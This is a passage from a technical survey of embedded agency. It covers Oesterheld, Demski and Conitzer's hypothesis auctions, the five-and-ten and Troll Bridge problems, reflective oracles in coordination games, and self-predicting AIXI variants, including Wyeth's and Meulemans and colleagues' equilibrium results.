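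*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) also uses a market, but its traders, called hypotheses, bid for the right to make the agent's decisions. Each hypothesis recommends an action and promises a reward between 0 and 1. The theory defines a reward only for the chosen action, so hypotheses can't bet on the reward another action would have produced.

An agent meets their criterion if it satisfies two conditions. First, its estimates of its own reward must not be too high on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting more reward than the agent estimates, the agent must justify rejecting it by repeatedly following its recommendations and getting rewards that fall short of its predictions by a total that grows without limit.

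An auction between hypotheses meets this criterion. Each hypothesis has some money and bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much lose their money. So that no hypothesis is shut out forever, each one also receives a small allowance, for example 1/(n·i²) for hypothesis i in round n. Each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time, while the total allowance per round shrinks towards zero.

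In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the first hypothesis recommends taking the 5 and promises a reward of 0.5, while the tenth recommends taking the 10 and promises 1. Both promises are accurate. At first the tenth has too little money to outbid the first. Once its allowance has given it slightly more than 0.5, it wins the bidding, receives 1 and can bid 1 in the next round. From then on the agent takes the 10. The first hypothesis can't prevent this by predicting that the 10 is worthless, because it can promise rewards only for the action it recommends.

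With the allowance above, the tenth hypothesis would need about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to collect its 0.5. The conditions also permit an allowance of 1/(√n·i²), which would cut this to about 660 rounds but give more money to bad hypotheses. Like logical induction, the theory guarantees good behaviour only in the long run.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if some efficient rule can always pick an option worth at least L, the agent's average reward eventually reaches at least L. If an option's payoffs look random to any reasoner with the agent's resources, the agent learns to value it at its average payoff. For example, it should learn to choose a payoff equal to a distant binary digit of π over a fixed sum below 1/2. The auction also takes little more computation than running its hypotheses. If they run in time proportional to some function g, the agent can run in time g multiplied by a factor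 that grows as slowly as one likes. The agent needs this extra time because a hypothesis able to compute its choice could always recommend something else.

Under the theory, the agent should take the 5 in Garrabrant's version of Newcomb's problem if the predictor foresees all the agent's choices, including its tests. Taking the 5 then always gives 0.105, so by the theorem the agent must earn at least that on average. If the predictor can't foresee the tests, taking the 5 no longer has a guaranteed value and the theorem doesn't apply.

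Oesterheld and colleagues chose not to judge agents by regret, the measure Kosoy favours, because minimising regret can lead to the wrong behaviour when the environment predicts the agent. In one of their examples, an agent takes action 1 with probability p. Action 1 pays 1/4 + p/2, and action 2 pays p/4 more. An agent that always takes action 1 earns 3/4, but its regret is 1/4 because action 2 would have paid 1. An agent that always takes action 2 has no regret but earns only 1/4, so minimising regret leads to the lower reward.

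Two such agents can also learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, even though each cares only about the current round. The proof shows only that some pairs do so. In the pairs it constructs, each agent tests its tempting alternatives only when the other is playing the most damaging move, so defection never looks profitable. Without this coordination, agents might learn to behave differently.

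The auction doesn't overcome Garrabrant's other obstacle. In the hidden-bit problem, a hypothesis that recommends the 5 when the bit is 0 must outbid one that accurately promises 0.010 for the 10, and it then receives only 0.005. Its recommendation raises the reward in rounds when the bit is 1, but any hypothesis that recommends the 10 in those rounds can receive the higher reward. An agent that always takes the 10 can therefore meet the criterion.

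Troll Bridge is less of a threat because the criterion doesn't give proofs special authority. If a hypothesis that recommends crossing wins the auction, the agent can cross and find that the bridge is safe. But if the troll blew up the bridge during every test, the agent would learn to stay away, as would any learner that isn't optimistic from the start.

Despite these successes, Oesterheld and colleagues' theory so far replaces logical inductors in decision-making and doesn't show how to use them. The agent estimates its own rewards and needs no probabilities for mathematical statements. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that a logical inductor with some randomisation could be used to build one of their agents, but they haven't proved it. They also leave open whether their criterion could be changed to imply the kind of coherence that logical inductors have.

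The auction also covers only decisions judged by their immediate reward. Others have tried to extend it to long plans, but they must then decide who owns a plan before it pays off. Suppose an action leads to a coin toss that pays 15 on heads and 5 on tails. A sensible bidder would pay up to 10 for it. If owners must sell to anyone who offers more than they paid, a rival can wait for the toss and, if it lands heads, buy the plan for just over 10. The original bidder then gets about 10 on heads and 5 on tails, an average of 7.5, so it will bid no more than 7.5 and may lose to a worse plan worth 8. If owners never have to sell, a bidder that was rich at the start can keep control of decisions long after better bidders appear.

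### A mistake or a preference

According to a more recent proposal for building on logical induction, Garrabrant's example is valid but doesn't show a failure. The order in which the algorithm lists its traders determines which traders start with the most influence. On this reading, an agent that always takes the 5 strongly prefers the 5, and a utility function that ranks the 10 higher doesn't describe that agent. Anyone who wanted an agent that takes the 10 could list the traders in a different order.

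The proposal is part of a wider attempt to define actions and goals as kinds of belief, in which an action is something that happens because the agent predicts it. *An informal definition of goals for embedded agents* defines goals as events that the agent considers likely, but only if it acts to bring them about. For example, dinner is a goal for someone who expects to eat at eight and expects no dinner unless she cooks. Richard Ngo, who mentored that work, develops a related view in *Agents as webs of beliefs*, where people choose among self-fulfilling beliefs about themselves. He argues that this explains procrastination better than the standard theory, because knowing the best action is only one influence on what people expect themselves to do. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* applies the idea to language models by treating their outputs as actions of a system that predicts itself.

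These definitions have some appeal as a way of describing agents, because standard decision theory takes actions and goals as given, whereas the definitions are meant to identify what in an embedded agent they correspond to. They need more work, since some things that fit the definition of an action intuitively aren't actions. It is also awkward that, if choosing means being uncertain about one's own next step, a logical inductor has less and less choice as its beliefs settle.

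But the proposal doesn't answer Garrabrant's objection. Garrabrant's agent compares the expected utility of the 5 and the 10 and takes the larger. If someone corrected only its belief about the 10, it would take the 10, whereas an agent that preferred the 5 would still take the 5 with accurate beliefs. Garrabrant's agent therefore takes the 5 because of a false belief, even if an observer could predict its behaviour equally well by calling it a preference.

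The proposal's defence is that if taking the 5 conflicted with the agent's preferences, some wealthy trader would be pushing it towards the 10 and might eventually win. In Garrabrant's example, no trader can become wealthy by pushing for the 10, because bets about the 10 are void until the agent takes it. Listing the traders in another order would help with this choice, but to choose that order a designer would have to know which action was better, which the agent was supposed to find out. The definition of a goal has the same weakness, because the agent expects to get a utility of 0.5, and only by taking the 5, so 0.5 counts as its goal whatever its designer wanted.

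## Whether reflective oracles explain how embedded agents should act

Agents with a reflective oracle already have a decision rule, which is to take the action with the highest expected reward. But a game may have several equilibria, and something has to pick one. These agents also predict their opponents but not themselves, even though an embedded agent's own future actions are also part of its world.

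### Where the coordination comes from

Two friends who can't contact each other must each go to a concert or a café. Each gets a utility of 1 if they meet at the concert, 0.5 if they meet at the café and 0 if they miss each other. Let action 1 be going to the concert, and let b be the probability that the other friend goes there. Going to the concert has expected utility b, and going to the café has expected utility (1 − b)/2. By the formula from matching pennies, each friend's auxiliary program outputs 1 with probability 1/4 + 3b/4, which is above 1/2 exactly when b is above 1/3.

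A reflective oracle can answer the friends' questions consistently in three ways:

| Oracle's answer to each friend | What the friends do | Expected utility for each |
|---|---|---|
| Always yes | Both go to the concert | 1 |
| Always no | Both go to the café | 0.5 |
| Yes a third of the time | Each goes to the concert with probability 1/3 | 0.33 |

As with the two drivers choosing a side of the road, only the oracle determines the outcome. Nothing in its definition favours the concert, although both friends would prefer it. If one friend consults an oracle that always answers yes and the other consults one that always answers no, they don't meet, even though either oracle would have been right if both friends had consulted it.

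Wyeth and colleagues write that a reflective oracle "selects a commonly-known fixed point" for the players' beliefs about each other. In a coordination game, knowing which equilibrium everyone will play is most of what the players need, and, as Kosoy objected, the oracle provides this knowledge without any negotiation. Wyeth and colleagues themselves doubt that the assumption of a shared oracle can be justified, which matters in practice because the players rely on that oracle to coordinate.

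The assumption that agents share an oracle is easiest to defend when they have a common design. Leike and colleagues give a definite procedure for finding an oracle, so two agents that use the same version of it to approximate their oracle will approach the same answers. Agents from rival designers might list their programs in a different order and settle on different oracles. In a repeated game, each could still learn the other's behavior if an ordinary program can describe it. But the theorems no longer guarantee this, because a list of programs that consult one oracle might not include an opponent that consults another.

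Wyeth wrote in July 2025 that reflective oracles are a reasonable model of agents that reason about others of similar or lower intelligence. That claim is about how much the agents can work out, and equally intelligent agents could still disagree about which equilibrium to play. For an agent that plays against copies of itself, he suggested choosing a special "cooperative" oracle, but he had not studied the idea.

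### From planning actions to predicting them

AIXI predicts only its percepts, which are its observations and rewards. It treats its current and future actions as inputs that it will be free to set, so it plans next week's actions and assumes it will take them, without predicting what it is likely to do.

The obvious way to include an agent in its own world-model is to apply Solomonoff's method to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, which Wyeth tried when he began working with Hutter. But the resulting agent is more powerful than any program in its mixture, so its actions may form a sequence that none of its hypotheses describes. Wyeth and Hutter showed that the agent's predictions can then fail to converge for some sequences of actions, though they don't know whether it would ever take such actions.

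Catt and colleagues proposed a different self-predicting agent, Self-AIXI, in 2023. It keeps one mixture of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy. It takes the action that it estimates would earn the most reward if it then behaved as the second mixture predicts. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, similarly trains a network to predict the moves that its own search will choose.

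Looking one step ahead can in principle be enough. At first the self-model has learned little, and the agent improves on its own habits by only one step. Once the self-model can predict those improvements, looking one step ahead is equivalent to planning two steps ahead, and then three as the self-model keeps learning. Catt and colleagues proved that under certain assumptions Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI.

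"Self-Predictive Universal AI" assumes, among other things, that the policies Self-AIXI considers include its actual policy. The paper gives no example of a set of policies with this property. Finding one is the grain of truth problem again, for an agent that is trying to predict itself.

Reflective oracles solve it as before, because a program with the oracle can carry out Self-AIXI's policy and the list contains every such program. Wyeth and colleagues proved a result of this kind, and Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google did so at about the same time in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*.

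### A robot that can't rely on its own behaviour

Wyeth's 2025 proposal returns to a single model of actions and percepts, now with a reflective oracle. Given the history h so far, the agent takes the action a with the highest value of

E[ total discounted future reward | h, a ]

The agent, which Wyeth calls self-reflective AIXI, treats taking action a as one more piece of evidence and predicts everything that would follow, including its own later actions. This is evidential decision theory applied to one action at a time.

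The main advantage over AIXI appears when something in the world interferes with the agent's actions. Suppose a robot is cleaning up after a nuclear accident. A shift in an ordinary room reliably earns 0.5. A shift in a radioactive room earns 1 if the robot works carefully and 0 if it doesn't, but radiation flips bits in its memory, so it works carefully in only 30% of those shifts. The robot's history records what it actually did.

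Everything AIXI sees in the radioactive room confirms that careful work earns 1 and careless work earns 0. Since it expects to choose its own actions, it plans to be careful next time, values the shift at 1 and goes back in. It can repeat this forever. Self-reflective AIXI learns that after entering the room it is careful only 30% of the time, so it values the shift at 0.3 and chooses an ordinary room.

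Soares had earlier criticised AIXI with a different example, a box of prizes that destroys itself if it detects the heat of an agent's heavy computation. He argued that AIXI could never conceive of its thinking as a physical process that gives off heat. Wyeth doesn't find this convincing, because a practical version of AIXI that controls its own computations could learn their consequences as it learns anything else. He thinks overheating is a real difficulty for AIXI only if it makes the agent do things it didn't intend.

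Wyeth gives two conditions under which his agent's choices become nearly optimal, given the interference. First, the environment, the agent and the interference must all be programs that consult the oracle. Second, the interference must give every action at least some fixed chance of happening at every step. Wyeth admits that the second condition indirectly adds exploration, since an agent that sometimes does things by accident finds out what they lead to. The guarantee doesn't cover a robot that makes errors in only one room, because its errors can't happen at every step.

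The agent can also fail to correct a simple fault. If a crossed wire always swaps left and right, the agent may work out that moving left is best, select left and move right. Wyeth's earlier "hardened" version of AIXI avoids this by recalculating at every step which actions it had intended. He defends the newer agent by arguing that a decision theory should identify the action one wants to happen. That is a fair description of decision theory's purpose, but an engineer would still have to fix the wire, and one might expect an embedded agent to notice the fault.

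Wyeth also shows that, given the oracle, using one joint model instead of Self-AIXI's two separate ones makes little difference. Each kind of model assigns every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other assigns it. Their predictions about what the agent actually does and sees therefore agree in the long run, although they can still differ about actions the agent never takes.

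Those actions matter most if the agent reads its own source code and becomes almost certain of its next move. The mixture never gives a finite history a probability of zero, so the value of every alternative stays defined. But Wyeth doesn't settle what happens when an alternative's probability becomes extremely small, which is the case where logical inductors ran into the five-and-ten problem.

### Sink or swim

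An agent that predicts its own actions may predict them wrongly and never find out. Wyeth gives an example, which he credits to Diffractor, of an agent that wants to reach another island. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown. The best plan is to jump in and swim.

The plan can fail, as a numerical example shows. Suppose each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, and total rewards are scaled so that earning 1 in every round is worth 1. Staying ashore earns 0.5 a round, so it is worth 0.5. The agent earns nothing in the round in which it jumps. If it then swims, it earns 1 in every later round, which makes jumping worth 0.9. If it sinks, it earns nothing ever again.

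If the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that it would swim once in the water, it values jumping at 0.54. It jumps, finds that swimming is the better choice and reaches the island. If it thinks the chance is 50%, it values jumping at 0.45 and stays ashore. Its later observations confirm that it stays ashore, but it learns nothing about what it would do in the water. Yet it would certainly swim if it jumped, because swimming would then be worth 1 and sinking 0.

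AIXI would jump straight away because it assumes that it will carry out its plans. The same assumption makes it go back into the radioactive room. Wyeth suspects that the trade-off is inherent, because an agent that always trusts itself can't learn when its trust is misplaced.

Catt and colleagues avoid the problem in their proof by adding an assumption. At any point, an agent's shortfall is the difference between the best possible future reward and the reward it expects from its own predicted behaviour. They assume that an unusual action does not lead to a much larger shortfall, on average, than the agent's usual action. With a discount of 90%, the ratio of the first shortfall to the second must stay below about 1.11.

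In the example, the agent's shortfall after another round ashore is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. After jumping, with a 50% expectation of swimming, it is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The ratio of the second to the first is 1.25, so the assumption fails. It would hold if the agent put its chance of swimming above about 56%, which is also when the agent would jump. Wyeth complains that the assumption "essentially assumes the conclusion", and in this example the two are equivalent.

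An agent that planned two steps ahead would choose both the jump and the first stroke, so it would cross this strait. A wider strait with more chances to sink could still stop it. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of planning steps, there is a computable environment in which an agent with a Solomonoff-style prior never learns to act optimally by its own model, even though its hypotheses include the truth. This also disproves Catt and colleagues' conjecture that their assumption holds for all reasonable lists of hypotheses, except perhaps a few exotic ones.

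The proof relies on a specially chosen environment and programming language, where the language determines how simple each hypothesis is. It rules out an unconditional guarantee by showing that an unlucky prior can trap the agent, but it doesn't show that most priors do.

### A broken theorem about self-trust

Wyeth tried to replace Catt and colleagues' assumption with a clearer one. Let H be the hypothesis that combines the true environment with the agent's actual policy. According to his theorem, if the environment is deterministic and the agent gives H a probability close enough to 1, the agent earns nearly as much as the best possible policy. An agent that always took the best next step and expected to go on doing so would then need no other reason to trust itself.

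His post now includes a note that the theorem "is currently broken". The proof fails because an agent can undervalue actions it doesn't take, even if it predicts its own behaviour almost perfectly.

In the strait example, suppose the agent gives 99% probability to a hypothesis H, under which it stays ashore but would swim if it were in the water. Nearly all the remaining 1% goes to a hypothesis under which it jumps and then sinks. H predicts with certainty that the agent will stay ashore, so jumping would refute H. When the agent evaluates jumping, it has to suppose that it jumps, which rules out H and leaves almost all the probability on sinking. It therefore stays ashore, as H predicts. Raising its confidence in H from 99% to 99.9999% would not change its choice, because jumping would still refute H.

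The theorem therefore needs more than a repaired proof. Wyeth doesn't think it is true as stated. He suggests that cooperative oracles might make some version of it work, but his post doesn't give one. For now, his agent has a well-defined rule for choosing actions and can learn that its behaviour is unreliable, but it has no general guarantee of acting well when its behaviour is reliable.

### One model of the whole universe

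Meulemans and colleagues build a larger theory on a similar idea. Each of their agent's hypotheses, which they call a universe, completely describes how the agent and its surroundings behave. The agent updates its probabilities over universes after each of its own actions and each percept. Like Wyeth's agent, it estimates an action's value by conditioning on that action.

An action can then be evidence about other agents. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays a single round against an exact copy of itself. Both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A causal decision theorist defects because its choice can't change its copy's move. Meulemans and colleagues' agent reasons that whichever move it makes, its copy will have made the same one, so it compares 2 with 1 and cooperates.

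They also consider copies that play repeatedly without knowing they are copies, each caring only about the current round. Each starts with some probability that its opponent has the same policy, and assumes that the opponent's policy is otherwise drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Cooperating gains 1 if the opponent is a copy, while defecting against a non-copy gains 1 whatever the opponent does. The agent therefore cooperates once it thinks its opponent is more likely than not to be a copy.

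Suppose the initial probability of a copy is 10%. Suppose also that 5% of the policies in the distribution always defect against a defector, and that half the others give up defecting in each round. Both agents start by defecting, and each identical move makes it more likely that they are the same:

| Rounds of mutual defection | Chance that a random policy would have defected throughout | Probability that the opponent is a copy |
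|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% |
| 1 | 53% | 17% |
| 2 | 29% | 28% |
| 3 | 17% | 40% |
| 4 | 11% | 50.4% |

They cooperate from the fifth round on. If they had started at 4% instead, the probability would never have risen above about 45%, and they would have defected forever. Both outcomes are equilibria in Meulemans and colleagues' sense. The prior determines which one the agents reach, as the oracle did in the meeting game.

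Meulemans and colleagues argue that simplicity favours a high starting probability, because a universe with two identical agents takes little more than half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. They prove that a Solomonoff-style prior always links an agent's policy to its environment to some degree, but not that the link is strong enough to produce cooperation in a particular game. Whether it is strong enough depends on the language used to measure simplicity.

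The link can also improve predictions. If a universe has a prior probability of 2^(−100), while its agent and its environment separately have probabilities of 2^(−90) each, the total log loss is at most 100 bits for the joint model and at most 180 bits for separate models. These are only upper limits, and Meulemans and colleagues know of cases where the two kinds of model predict equally well. But the joint model never does worse on average over universes weighted by the prior.

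A conventional agent that also has to learn the rules of the game can reach the same cooperative outcome by believing that its environment copies its moves. That belief is wrong about causation, but the agent's observations never contradict it. Meulemans and colleagues show that in such general settings the two kinds of agent have exactly the same equilibria if each agent is judged by its own beliefs, though they differ in what justifies those beliefs.

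### The reflective universal inductor

Agents that predict themselves still need hypotheses that contain agents like themselves. Meulemans and colleagues show that an ordinary reflective oracle can provide these hypotheses, then offer an alternative called the reflective universal inductor, a Solomonoff-style mixture of programs that can consult the mixture's own predictions. The programs do this through an oracle that answers whether, after history h, the probability that the next bit is b is greater than p. As with a reflective oracle, the answer may be random only when that probability equals p. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an inductor exists for every prior whose weights a program can approximate from below.

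A reflective oracle's arbitrary choices about programs that never halt can affect a mixture's predictions. The reflective universal inductor instead leaves the missing probability unassigned, as Solomonoff's method does. Its hypotheses can respond to its predictions, somewhat as traders in a logical inductor respond to prices.

But agents that use it must share a prior as well as an oracle, whereas agents with different priors can share a reflective oracle. The existence proof also requires a limit, fixed before any queries, on how many queries a program makes per bit of output. This rules out exact planning over an unlimited future, so the agents plan over a finite number of steps with small errors. It is also not known whether a given prior determines only one such inductor. If there are several, choosing between them could again settle questions the agents have not settled for themselves.

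### What the equilibrium theorems assume

The convergence theorems in Meulemans and colleagues' paper share two conditions. The agent's model must contain a grain of truth about the universe that includes the agent itself, and it must give every finite history some positive probability. The second condition keeps the value of every action defined. Beyond these, the theorems differ in what they require and conclude:

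| Setting | How far agents plan | Further assumptions | Where play settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known repeated game, all moves visible | Without limit | None | Near a subjective embedded equilibrium |
| Known repeated game, all moves visible | Without limit | All agents have the same model | Near an embedded equilibrium |
| Unknown game, private observations | Without limit | None | Near a subjective equilibrium with correlated information |
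| Unknown game, private observations | A fixed number of steps | Catt and colleagues' condition and two more on the model | Approximately as in the row above |
| Unknown game, private observations | A number of steps that grows without limit | Planning errors shrink to zero | Approximately as in the third row |

In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is best according to its own model, and the model correctly predicts what actually happens. An embedded equilibrium also requires the agents to agree on how everyone else's behaviour would differ if one of them acted differently. Mutual cooperation between two copies of the same agent is an embedded equilibrium if they agree that their moves always match.

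The grain of truth has been proved for particular agents, not just assumed. For agents with a reflective oracle, the proof covers any number of players in any environment that a program with the oracle can describe. It still assumes, as the meeting game does, that all the players consult the same oracle. The result for the reflective universal inductor also requires a shared prior.

The conclusions for unknown games are also weaker than they look. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies forms a subjective embedded equilibrium given suitable beliefs, and dogmatic beliefs like those of the two Bayesians in matching pennies are enough. Convergence to such an equilibrium therefore does not rule out any deterministic behaviour, however foolish. The 2016 theorem for Thompson samplers in unknown games is stronger in this respect because it concerns the rewards players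 could actually get. Meulemans and colleagues leave adding that kind of exploration to their theory for future work.

Known repeated games give more informative results, but even there, two agents with different models may settle into behaviour that matches no embedded equilibrium. Which behaviour counts as an embedded equilibrium depends on how the agents' policies are connected, which the theory takes as given. Mutual cooperation between copies is an equilibrium under one assumption about that connection, while Nash equilibria qualify if each player's policy is assumed to be fixed independently of the others'.

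Planning further ahead over time avoids Catt and colleagues' condition but reintroduces AIXI's mistake. An agent that plans k steps ahead assumes that it will carry out the best action at each of those steps. As k grows, the agent relies less on its self-model and more on its plans. In the radioactive room, the robot values a shift at 1 instead of 0.3 if it plans even one further action. The convergence theorems don't cover that robot, because they assume that agents take the actions their policies select.
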